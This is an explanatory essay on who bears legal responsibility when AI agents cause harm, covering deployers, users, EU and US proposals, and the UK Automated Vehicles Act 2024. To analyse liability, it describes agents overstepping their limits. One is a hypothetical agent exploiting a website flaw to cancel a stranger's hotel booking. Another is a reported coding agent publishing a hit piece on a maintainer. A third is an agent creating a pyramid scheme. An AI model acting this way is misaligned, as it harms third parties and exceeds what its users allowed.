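# What users still owe when a deployer is legally responsible for an AI agent

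## Agents, deployers, users and the kinds of legal responsibility

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal a person has set. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and run calendars, and individuals use them to shop and make bookings. Because agents act, they can harm people who had nothing to do with them. A law could address such harm by making a single organisation, the accountable deployer, legally responsible for how an agent behaves. This could be the organisation that built the underlying model, built the agent or runs it. Such a law would not settle which responsibilities remain with the user, the person who launched the agent and gave it its task.

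Suppose a woman tells an agent to book a room at a particular hotel, which turns out to be full. The agent finds a flaw in the hotel's website that exposes other guests' reservations, and uses it to cancel one and take the room. The guest whose reservation it cancelled arrives late at night and has to pay twice as much for a room elsewhere. The woman did not ask for this and learns of it only later. The company that sold her the agent did not want it either. Who owes the guest the money? If the company owes it, does the woman still bear any responsibility?

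Something similar has already happened, though it involved a person's reputation rather than a hotel room. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a software maintainer's report that, after he turned down a coding agent's contribution in February 2026, the agent wrote and published a personal "hit piece" about him. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to find bugs, respond to other people's comments and write blog posts, and reportedly did not review the post before it was published.

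### What sets an agent apart from a chatbot

A chatbot can name the best train from Paris to London, and an agent, as Krook puts it in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), will also buy the ticket. The difference matters in law because a person may no longer review the machine's output before it takes effect. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and chooses whether to send it. But when someone tells an agent to book the cheapest flight, Yao points out, the agent may compare airlines, enter the card details and complete the purchase with no further human input.

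Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened a working group of more than twenty lawyers, officials and industry representatives on this subject. The resulting discussion paper, IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026), identifies three features that matter for liability. Autonomy is the degree to which the system runs without a human between instruction and outcome. Planning is the capacity to break a goal into smaller tasks and try another route when the first fails. For example, an agent that finds a hotel full might cancel a stranger's booking to free a room. Action through tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, gives the plan effects outside the conversation, and the range of tools largely determines how much damage a bad plan can do.

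These features weaken the two conditions courts have usually relied on to assign responsibility for software. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), tort law, the law of civil wrongs, can generally find a responsible party as long as either the user controls the output or the maker can foresee the uses and harms. Users of ordinary generative AI do control the output, so someone who has ChatGPT draft a contract and signs it without correcting the errors will probably bear the consequences. Users have less control over an agent. In Yao's shorthand, the human controls the "what" and the agent the "how". *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) describes the agent's autonomy as partial, because the user still sets the objective and the constraints, but the steps vary from one run to the next and nobody can reliably predict them.

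An agent's partial autonomy shifts responsibility towards the companies but does not free the user of it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, took roughly this view of English law in a legal statement of July 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. In California, as Yao explains, the statute AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. That includes users such as the woman in the example.

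### The chain from developer to stranger

"The company" in the Lisbon case is usually several companies. The table below uses the categories from IMDA's working group and adds each company's part in the booking and the main things it cannot control.

| Actor | Part in the Lisbon booking | Outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model that does the planning | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
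| Tool provider | Supplies the software that clicks and types in a browser | When the agent calls on the tool, and for what |
| Platform provider | Offers the toolkit for building agents | What agent the builder makes with it |
| System provider | Builds the travel agent and offers it to customers | How customers use it and rely on it |
| Deployer | Uses the agent for its own business, as a travel firm might | Design flaws and failures of outside tools |
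| User | Sets the goal, the limits and the access | Design flaws and failures of outside tools |
| Third party | Loses the room | Every decision further up the chain |

IMDA offers these as archetypes, not legal definitions. One company can fill several roles, as model developers often do when they sell their own consumer agents. A role can also be unfilled. If the woman subscribes directly to the system provider's product, her case has no deployer in IMDA's sense, meaning an enterprise that uses the agent for its own purposes.

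The parties in this chain with more control over the agent's behaviour know less about the specific task. The model developer has the most influence over how the agent tends to behave but is the least likely to know that someone will use it to book a room in Lisbon. The user knows exactly what the task is but can do almost nothing about the agent's tendencies. The stranger has neither knowledge nor control, and before suing anyone for carelessness would have to find out whether the fault lay in the model's training, the system provider's safeguards or the woman's instructions. Some members of the working group considered this an ordinary problem of proof that courts could manage. Others thought the difficulty was far greater with AI than in other cases.

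### Criminal, regulatory, civil and contractual responsibility

"Responsible" covers several legal relationships, and a law that moves one of them can leave the rest exactly where they were.

Criminal responsibility is owed to the state, which punishes, and for serious crimes it usually depends on a guilty state of mind. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the agent is not a legal person and cannot have intentions in the legal sense, so Krook concludes that possibly no one is guilty. Krook's proposals for closing this gap include holding users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. The user would probably escape guilt only for crimes that require intention. Recklessness is enough for some offences, and a user who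 had seen the same agent break the law the week before would be in a much weaker position.

Regulatory responsibility comes from rules that a public authority enforces, typically with fines or orders, and it can apply before anyone has been harmed. The EU's AI Act is mainly law of this kind. Civil responsibility is owed to the injured person, who can claim compensation, and carelessness is generally enough to make someone liable. So the user in Krook's pyramid scheme example might be innocent of any crime and still lose a civil claim brought by the people who put money into the scheme.

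Contractual responsibility comes from promises and ordinarily binds only the people who made them, a rule lawyers call privity. If the Lisbon agent's terms make the user responsible for every consequence of its actions, they may determine, subject to consumer law, who bears the loss between the woman and the company. But they cannot take away the stranger's claim against the company, because the stranger never agreed to them.

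Lawmakers deliberately kept these relationships separate in an amendment to the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the operative text, state that the ban does not prevent criminal prosecution or displace individuals' remedies under national law. One act can therefore lead to a fine, a prosecution and a damages claim. So a statute making an accountable deployer pay the stranger in Lisbon would not, without further wording, protect the woman from prosecution or release her from her contract with the airline.

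### How civil law decides who pays

Negligence is the main basis for a claim where no contract exists. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable type of harm. A system provider that released the travel agent without testing whether it stays out of other customers' bookings would be an obvious defendant.

An agent's unpredictability is a limited defence here, because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. In IMDA's example, a company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might lose people money. The distinction can be hard to draw, and it doesn't help claimants when a general-purpose agent causes a type of harm that nobody anticipated.

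*Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the Taskforce's expert group, reports that under the English law of negligence a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. It adds that the maker of a general-purpose model mostly escapes liability for unforeseeable uses. On that view, the woman's liability depends on whether she was careless, for instance by using the agent when she had reason to know that it broke into things.

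Strict liability requires no proof of negligence. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the court held a landowner liable when water from his reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, even though he had not been negligent himself. Some members of IMDA's working group found the escaping water a useful analogy for an agent that strays from its instructions. Others did not want to class agents with dangerous things.

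Product liability is strict liability for defective goods. If a household robot's faulty software makes it burn down a kitchen, the owner can claim from the manufacturer without showing how the mistake arose. Whether a purely digital agent counts as a product varies from place to place. According to Whittaker, it probably does not under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, though the Law Commission has announced a review. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers AI systems that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Even if software did qualify under the English rules, they would give the stranger in Lisbon little help. They cover death, injury and damage to private property, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, so the stranger could not use them to recover the extra cost of a hotel room.

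Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, the employer is liable, even if it hired and trained the driver carefully. In the Taskforce's view, English law does not treat an AI agent like an employee in this way, because an AI system is not a person and so commits no wrong for which someone else could be liable. An employer is still liable when a human employee uses AI carelessly at work.

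American writers are more willing to borrow from employment law. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but not the method. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, and Yao would instead hold the developer or deployer liable for the agent's high-risk choices.

The choice of analogy affects how much the user pays, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, makes it possible to calculate the difference. Suppose the victim bears 10% of the fault, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. The system cannot pay, so others must bear its share. If the law treats the system as the deployer's employee, the deployer takes on all 15 points, for a total of 55%, and the user stays at 35%. If jurors instead scale up the remaining shares until they add to 100%, the victim bears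 about 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%. On a loss of £10,000, the user's part rises from £3,500 to about £4,100 for the same conduct.

If none of these doctrines applies, the person who suffered the loss bears it. Slaughter and May note that this is the ordinary position in English law when there is no fault and no contract. If everyone in the Lisbon case took reasonable care and the agent still cancelled the reservation, the stranger probably pays for the second room. A rule that names an accountable deployer in advance would change that outcome, provided it did not require proof of fault.

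### Duty and liability

A duty is something a person must do or refrain from doing, and liability is what that person answers for afterwards. They often go together, but a motorist who runs a red light on an empty road has broken a duty and owes nobody compensation. The employer of the careless delivery driver owes compensation even though it has broken no duty of its own.

With AI agents, duty and liability have to be separated to some extent, because the agent itself can hold neither. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses Indian law, concludes: "An AI agent can owe nothing, so the duty must be relocated". A legislature can relocate the duty to one person and the liability to another. It could make the company pay for whatever the agent does on the hotel's website and still forbid the woman to give the agent a credit card that is not hers. A user who was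 not liable for the agent's conduct would then still have duties. If she broke one, she might be fined or lose her protection from liability, even if the company had already paid the victim.

### Who counts as a deployer

Much legislation places its duties on "deployers", but the word has no settled meaning. The EU AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in the course of "a personal non-professional activity". The amendments of July 2026 changed other definitions in that article but not this one. By contrast, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for "the person's own personal or commercial use" or for use by a third party.

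So the woman booking her weekend in Lisbon would be a deployer under the American bill but is not one in the EU. Being a deployer would not by itself make her liable under the bill. If she were a self-employed consultant booking the same room for a client meeting, she would be a deployer in the EU too, even with the same agent and the same instruction. IMDA's group briefly considered calling private people deployers, since they set the agent's goals and limits, but decided to keep them as users.

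The legal term for the company that sells her the agent also varies by law. In the EU, the company is a "provider" if it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the bill, it could be both a developer and, alongside its customer, a deployer.

Under the EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images, using an AI system to make them is unlawful only where "the deployer" does so. On a literal reading of the definition, someone who makes these images at home for private reasons is not a deployer, so the ban on use does not cover that person. Any punishment would have to come from criminal law.

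## How UK self-driving law divides duties between company and user

In May 2024 the UK Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers Great Britain. The Act makes one company responsible for how a self-driving car behaves and sets out the duties left to the person using it. The person in the driving seat commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, but still has to insure the car, check the children's seatbelts and pay the tolls. Most of the Act does not apply yet, so its detailed division of duties has not been tested in practice.

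The division of duties in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the report of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the two public bodies that recommend law reform. Part 2 of the Act, which deals with users, covers only crimes and penalty charges. Injured people would claim from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

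### The company, the user-in-charge and the operator

The transport secretary has to authorise a car before it may count as self-driving. The car must be able to travel "autonomously", meaning that its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the car or the road in order to step in at once. It must also do so safely and legally. It meets the legal test if the risk of it breaking traffic rules is acceptably low. The transport secretary must publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation covers a particular feature, such as motorway driving, and specifies where and in what conditions the car can use it.

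Every authorised car needs an "authorised self-driving entity", the equivalent of the accountable deployer. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The Act requires the entity to be reputable, financially sound and competent, and leaves the details to regulations.

In the summary of their report, the Law Commissions proposed that the company could be the carmaker, the software developer or a partnership of the two. It would have to prove that it was closely involved in assessing the car's safety and that it could afford a recall. It would also have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for the conditions it will meet, and assess whether the car might treat some people worse than others, for example by responding badly to wheelchairs. A senior manager would sign the safety case and could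 be prosecuted for failing to take proper care to ensure it was accurate.

The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" once the feature is on. Section 46 also requires this person to be in the vehicle and in a position to take control, but not to be controlling it. The Law Commissions first proposed that a user-in-charge could stand outside the car, as long as they were within direct sight of it. Of the 79 people and organisations that answered, 37 agreed, 4 disagreed and 38 gave other answers. Several doubted that a person could regain control just by being able to see the car. The Law Commissions dropped the idea, reasoning that someone who has got out may turn round and walk away, and that a phone alert is no substitute for the lights, sounds and vibrations inside the car.

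Some features need nobody at the controls, as in a driverless taxi. The people inside are passengers, and a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on the journey. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) compare the operator to a bus company, which has to know where its vehicles are, maintain them and insure them. So the duties that a user-in-charge would have kept go to the operator, while the self-driving entity remains responsible for the driving.

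### Dynamic and non-dynamic offences

The law divides duties between company and user by separating dynamic from non-dynamic driving offences. Dynamic driving means watching the road and responding by steering, braking, accelerating or signalling. Speeding and careless driving are dynamic offences because they arise from doing this badly, while driving without insurance is non-dynamic. After a crash, stopping is a dynamic duty, but exchanging details with the other driver and reporting the crash to the police are non-dynamic.

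The Law Commissions' main reason for freeing users from dynamic offences was fairness. They argued that the state can't reasonably tell people they need not pay attention to the road and then prosecute them for failing to react to it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft's consultation response added a practical reason, which was that users who feared prosecution would feel obliged to keep watching the road. That would defeat much of the purpose of the technology and put people off using it.

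According to the Law Commissions' summary, research on human attention shows that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take an active part in it, and that they have little ability to respond once their attention has wandered. If the law made users supervise the driving, they would probably do it badly. The Law Commissions concluded that a user-in-charge should not have to react to anything except a proper request to take over, not even a burst tyre. By contrast, German law requires a response to "obvious circumstances", and French law requires one to emergency vehicles.

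Most consultees accepted the immunity, but the distinction was difficult to apply. Driving offences have built up over about 90 years with little consistency in who is liable for them. Some respondents thought parking needed more work, and respondents had mixed views on who should be responsible for the route. Many argued for technical solutions to roadworthiness, such as a car that will not start until a safety-critical software update is installed. The Law Commissions also hoped for such solutions. In the meantime, they left the duty to keep the car roadworthy with the user so that someone would always be responsible, and recommended a power to move it to the company later.

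DAC Beachcroft and the accountancy firm KPMG thought users should lose the immunity if they turn the feature on when they shouldn't. French law similarly protects only drivers who engaged the system in accordance with its terms of use. The Law Commissions rejected this approach because they feared that manufacturers would write ever longer terms to push responsibility onto users. If the terms ruled out heavy rain, for instance, users would have to judge whether the rain was heavy or moderate. The Law Commissions wanted the car to be designed so that nobody could switch the feature on in conditions it could not handle.

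This seems to me the most important choice in the scheme.

 It means that a user's honest mistake stays with the company, and only deliberate interference brings the driving offences back to the user.

The Law Commissions suggested drafting the immunity as a general principle with two open-ended lists of common offences. Parliament kept the principle but enacted no lists. Section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from any offence arising from "the way in which a vehicle is driven", which includes signals and lighting but excludes the driver's condition and qualifications. Ministers can clarify how existing traffic laws apply to users-in-charge, and courts will have to settle anything that remains unclear.

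### Six cases

Suppose a father owns a car with a self-driving feature authorised for most roads but not for freezing weather. He gets into the driving seat, puts his young daughter in the back and switches the feature on.

Suppose the car does 37 miles an hour where the limit is 30. The father has immunity under section 47, because speeding arises from the way the car is driven. The car has still committed a "traffic infraction", the Act's term for anything that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a human did it. According to the Law Commissions' summary, the police would pass the case to a regulator, which would find out from the company what went wrong. Penalties for the company would not be automatic. The regulator could choose a warning, a compliance order or a civil penalty, and in extreme cases could withdraw the authorisation. Under the scheme, the company risks prosecution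 mainly for misleading the regulator or withholding safety information. It is therefore possible that nobody would have committed a driving offence, even if the car drove in a way that would send a human driver to prison.

Suppose the car enters London's congestion charge zone and nobody pays the charge. Section 48 excludes unpaid tolls and charges from the immunity, so the father is liable even if the software picked the route. The Law Commissions counted choosing a lane as part of dynamic driving, but not choosing which roads to take. The company would therefore have been responsible if the car had strayed into a bus lane.

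**Bad parking.** If the car stops on a double yellow line, the father keeps his immunity while he sits in it with the feature on. If he chooses to get out and leave it there, he is liable for any parking offence under section 48. The Law Commissions wanted to change existing parking enforcement as little as possible. As with the toll, the father can be liable for a choice the software made, which suggests that control is not the only basis for dividing duties. It also matters who can easily check, and he can read a parking sign before he walks away.

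**An unbelted child.** The daughter has not fastened her seatbelt. This has nothing to do with how the car is driven, so the immunity does not apply. Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver under all other legislation, which makes the father liable under the ordinary seatbelt law. The same rule means that he must be licensed and sober. According to the Department for Transport, he must also stay awake and must not use a mobile phone. However, section 49 does not treat him as having caused something the car did unless he actually caused it.

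When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it issues a "transition demand", a request that the father take control within a set time. The request must be noticeable to anyone who could legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, and must leave enough time to take over. Reviews that the Law Commissions cite suggest that ten seconds may be enough, but the time needed depends on many factors. If the father does nothing, his immunity ends when the time runs out. Ignoring the request is not in itself an offence, and if the car parks itself safely and legally at the roadside, he may not be guilty of any offence. But early systems will probably just stop in their lane, and on a motorway that could make him guilty of stopping unlawfully, or of careless or even dangerous driving.

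An exception applies if the car fails to do what its authorisation requires when nobody takes over. If it swerves across the motorway instead of coming to a controlled stop, the father keeps his immunity for what results.

A user may take control only after the car has made a mistake. In the Law Commissions' example, a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and the user takes over too late to avoid a collision. The Law Commissions first proposed a defence only where a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". The Bar Council objected that this set the standard too high, and Connected Places Catapult, a transport innovation body, pointed out that someone who looks up to see an imminent crash will not drive as well as someone who has been concentrating all along. The Law Commissions then relaxed the test. Section 47 protects the user if the offence results from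 something the car did earlier, unless it also results from the user driving below the standard reasonably expected in the circumstances.

Consultees also worried about users who have a stroke or heart attack and cannot respond. Part 2 has no special rule for them, so they would have to rely on general criminal law. The Law Commissions say that law usually produces the right result, but in a complex and uncertain way.

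If the father blows a hairdryer on the temperature sensor so that the feature will switch on when it is below freezing, he loses his immunity. Section 48 removes it when the feature is on outside its authorised conditions because the user deliberately interfered with the equipment. He would also lose it if he knew that a friend had used the hairdryer. But he would keep it if the feature came on in the cold because the sensor was faulty.

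This exception is narrower in one respect than the Law Commissions recommended, because they wanted the immunity to end whenever a user deliberately interfered with how the system worked. As section 48 is worded, the exception would not cover a father who sabotaged the car on a warm day, in conditions for which it was authorised. He might still be guilty of the separate offence of interfering with a vehicle. In England and Wales, the Act would raise the maximum sentence for that offence to 14 years if the interference made an authorised car commit a traffic infraction that killed or seriously injured someone.

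### Proving the immunity

Under section 51, a user who wants to rely on the immunity must prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time and that he had not let the time for responding to a handover request run out. In English criminal law, this normally means showing that both points are more likely true than not. If he says that the car mishandled the period after an ignored request, he needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Section 51 does not require him to disprove tampering, so the prosecution presumably has to prove it.

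The father in the speeding case would therefore need evidence that the feature was on, and most of it would be in the car's data. The Act requires authorisations to make it possible to tell which feature is on at any moment, and the Law Commissions wanted cars to record when the system starts and stops. They also wanted companies to give users access to relevant data, but they discussed that duty in the context of civil claims. The Act allows regulations that require companies to collect and share data, but it does not guarantee users access to it. Until those regulations exist, it is unclear how easily an innocent user could prove that the car was driving.

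Section 51 also protects people who rely on an authorisation that the government has since changed, suspended or withdrawn. If the father could not reasonably be expected to know about the change, the law treats him as if the change had not happened. The transport secretary must impose requirements designed to make it less likely that people use a vehicle without knowing about such a change. A user who saw a clear warning on the dashboard and carried on would have a much weaker claim to protection.

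### Offences for users who set off unsafely

The Act creates offences for users whose own conduct makes a journey dangerous. Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle on a public road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature for driving without a user-in-charge is on and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If the father climbed into the back seat while the car drove, he could commit this offence. He would lose his immunity because he would no longer be a user-in-charge, but section 49 would still treat him as the driver until someone else took over or the feature went off. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five years if the car seriously injures someone and life if it kills someone. He would have a defence if he proved that he did not know the relevant facts and could not reasonably have been expected to know them.

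The offence also covers anyone who "causes or permits" another person to use a vehicle in this way. In the case law the Law Commissions discuss, only someone in a position to forbid the use, such as the owner or an employer, can permit it. The Law Commissions also recommended an offence of riding in a car that needed a user-in-charge and had none. They limited it to people who knew or ought to have known the facts, after consultees pointed out that it could catch children, blind people and sleeping passengers. Part 2 has no separate offence of this kind.

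Section 54 deals with cars in an obviously dangerous state when the user switches the feature on. The Law Commissions were concerned about cases like *R v Crossman*, in which a driver set off with a badly secured load that fell from his trailer and killed a pedestrian. A court convicted him of causing death by reckless driving. Without a new offence, a user-in-charge who did the same would have escaped that charge, because the immunity covers all the main dangerous and careless driving offences. The existing offence of using a vehicle in a dangerous condition generally carried a maximum fine of £2,500, compared with two years in prison for dangerous driving.

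The Law Commissions chose a separate offence for dangerous loads, rather than an exception to the immunity, so that they could tell users plainly that nobody could prosecute them for dangerous driving while the car was driving itself. The offence has the same maximum sentences as using a car without a driver or licensed oversight. It applies only if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the feature was switched on, so a user would not be guilty if a strap looked secure then but snapped an hour later.

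### What is in force in December 2026

Apart from some general provisions, the Act takes effect only on dates that ministers set by regulations, and they have so far brought a few parts into force.

| Provisions | Status |
|---|---|
| Part 1: authorisation, self-driving entities and operator licensing | Not in force |
| Sections 46–54: the immunity, its exceptions and the new offences | Not in force |
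| Sections 55–56: tampering with vehicle software and fitting unsuitable software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Part 5: permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Regulations restricting terms such as "self-driving" in marketing | Due to take effect on 7 January 2027 |

The Act's authorisation scheme and new offences were not in force on 11 June 2026, according to its official text, and there is no sign that ministers have brought them into force since. The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. The consultation on a draft ran until 9 September 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). The government planned to have the Act operating in 2026 but moved the date to late 2027 (Wikipedia, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*).

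No cars have been authorised under the scheme, so it has no users-in-charge and no record of results, and no court has had to decide whether an offence arose from the way a car was driven. The government has opened a pilot scheme for self-driving taxis and buses, with the first passenger services expected by the end of 2026. These pilots may show how safely the vehicles drive, but their customers will be passengers, so they will show little about whether people in the driving seat understand and carry out their remaining duties under the Act.

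## Who the accountable deployer is, and when a user becomes one

The transport secretary cannot authorise a self-driving car in Great Britain unless a company is responsible for how it drives. AI agents have no equivalent rule. A lawmaker who wanted one would first have to choose which company is responsible, since most agents involve several.

An accountable deployer would ideally meet four conditions. First, the law names it in advance, so that the guest who lost a room in Lisbon knows whom to claim compensation from. Second, it can change how the agent behaves, because otherwise making it pay would do little to prevent the next cancelled booking. Third, it can see what the agent does, because otherwise it will not notice problems and will struggle to show later that a user tampered with the safeguards. Fourth, it can pay compensation, from its own funds or through insurance. The UK's authorised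 self-driving entity has to meet something close to all four.

A legislature can create three of these conditions by naming a company, ordering it to keep logs and requiring it to carry insurance. Control is harder, because no law can restore a company's control over software that thousands of people have already copied.

### Four candidates

A statute could name any of the candidates below, so the table covers only the other three conditions.

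| Candidate | Can it change the agent? | Can it see what the agent does? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Yes, through training, unless others run their own copies | Only what passes through its own servers | Usually |
| Company that built the agent | Yes: instructions, tools, safeguards and choice of model | Yes, if it also hosts the agent | A large company can, a start-up perhaps not |
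| Business that runs the agent for its customers | Partly: prompts, permissions and the off switch | Mostly, through logs and complaints | Varies widely |
| Employer whose staff use the agent | Partly: accounts and permissions | Only on systems it manages | Usually |

Developers are attractive candidates for legal responsibility because there are few of them and the big ones are rich. Another reason is that, as Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, the law on agents still leaves liability gaps, especially for model developers. But holding the developer responsible would make one company answer for thousands of products it did not design. Its safest response might be to restrict what all its customers can build, including the careful ones.

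For a consumer product such as the Lisbon travel agent, the company that built the agent is a better choice. It wrote the agent's instructions and picked its tools, and with one update it could stop every customer's agent from touching strangers' bookings. It may depend on other suppliers for much of the product, and SCL's *When AI Acts* notes that this makes it harder to identify the "controller", the organisation that data protection law holds responsible. A liability rule could avoid that problem by holding whoever sells the finished agent liable and leaving that company to agree with its suppliers on how to split the cost.

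It is less clear who the accountable deployer is when a hotel chain buys an agent to handle refunds. The seller can fix a fault in every copy of the agent, but the hotel knows its own refund policy and hears from the guests. Guests also know the hotel but may never have heard of the seller. A law could name both, which would help a guest if one went bankrupt, but each might leave the checking to the other.

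An employer that chooses the agent, sets its permissions and keeps the logs is in much the same position as the hotel. It is in a far worse position when an employee uploads client files to an agent on a personal subscription. The employer may not know about the agent and so be unable to supervise it, but it may still have to pay for the employee's carelessness.

### The closest existing rules

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK regulators for competition and consumer protection, financial services, data protection and communications. On 30 October 2026 they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Their position is that an agent's autonomy does not diminish the responsibility of the organisations deploying it. In November the DRCF wrote to ministers about what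 the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market. Ruling out autonomy as an excuse does not settle which company in a chain of suppliers is the one deploying the agent.

In its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent that deals with their customers just as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business should test the agent before using it, or check that the supplier has trained it properly, and then have people review its work regularly. If a refund agent keeps overlooking a shop's extended returns policy, for example, the shop should quickly correct the prompts. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

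The CMA's comparison with employees is consistent with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system, because the CMA is describing the duties a business itself owes to consumers. The guidance therefore does little to help the guest in Lisbon, who was never a customer of the company that sold the agent.

Financial services come closest to having a licensing scheme for agents. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is aimed at technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a company may need authorisation if its agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice, and that calling itself a technology provider does not exempt it. Regulated firms and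 their senior managers remain responsible for AI systems they buy from suppliers. The Lisbon agent might fall within these rules because it handles payments. But licensing a company to provide payment services would not involve assessing how its agent behaves on a hotel's website.

The EU's AI Act gives deployers a longer list of duties, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

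Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. Some disclosure duties, including labelling deepfakes, have applied since 2 August 2026. An agent that books hotel rooms is not normally high-risk, so a travel firm using one would have few duties under the Act even after 2028.

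According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, US consumer protection law already applies to a company's own agents, although criminal hacking laws may not apply as broadly. A Senate bill would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, keep a list of trusted, secure agents, according to the *AI AGENT Act* summary from Senator Warner's office. The bill would also guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms. It would require agents to show websites that they had valid authorisation, and let the commission act quickly against products that betrayed consumers' trust.

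The bill would also impose a duty of loyalty to the user. An agent would have to act transparently in the user's best interest, and could use personal data for profit only where strictly necessary. The summary places this duty on "AI agents", but in practice the bill would have to bind the companies behind them. The bill's listed aims include protecting businesses and online providers from abusive agents, but the summary does not cover who would compensate a stranger or bear the cost of a mistaken purchase. A duty of loyalty would do little for the guest in Lisbon, because an agent that cancels someone else's booking to find its user a room is already putting its user first.

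None of these rules creates a general authorisation scheme for AI agents. In the UK, the EU and the US, a company can sell an ordinary travel or scheduling agent without first showing a public body that it can control the agent and pay for the harm the agent causes.

### When a user crosses the line

The same four conditions help to show when a user has become an accountable deployer. The most useful question is whether the user has taken over control of the agent from the company that would otherwise be accountable for it, which matters more than how much the user has typed.

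A user who rewrites the agent's standing instructions, the text it receives with every task, does not necessarily become its deployer. The woman in the Lisbon case would still be a user if she told her travel agent always to look for the cheapest room and not to give up easily. The company runs the agent on its own servers, can override her instructions and should expect customers to write that sort of thing, so its safeguards ought to work even when a customer is pushy.

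The position changes if she runs the agent herself. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that connects a language model of the owner's choice to tools, a memory and messaging services. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw keeps the agent's personality and operating instructions in plain text files and feeds them to the model on every turn. On a personal computer, the agent can by default reach all the files, accounts and services on the machine. The only limits a company places on how the agent acts on its owner's instructions are those the developer has trained into the model.

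How much the owner takes over depends on the model. If they connect OpenClaw to a commercial model, every request still goes to the model's developer, which can refuse it or close the account. An owner who uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can run it at home without involving the developer. The developer then has no logs of what the agent did and cannot recall the model. The owner is therefore the only one who can switch the agent off, which makes them the most plausible accountable deployer.

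A serious objection to this is that a hobbyist may have no insurance and little money, and may not understand the software any better than the woman booking a hotel. Giving that person all the duties of a company could discourage harmless experiments without getting victims paid. A legislature could limit the burden by, for example, requiring insurance only for agents that can spend money or publish under their own accounts, and leaving other agents to ordinary negligence law. It could also keep the developer responsible for dangerous tendencies the model already had at release. Even if the law treated the hobbyist as a mere user, there would still be no company able to control the agent.

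EU law already has a rule for people who take over someone else's system. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the much heavier duties that involves, in any of three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- it makes a substantial modification to the system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

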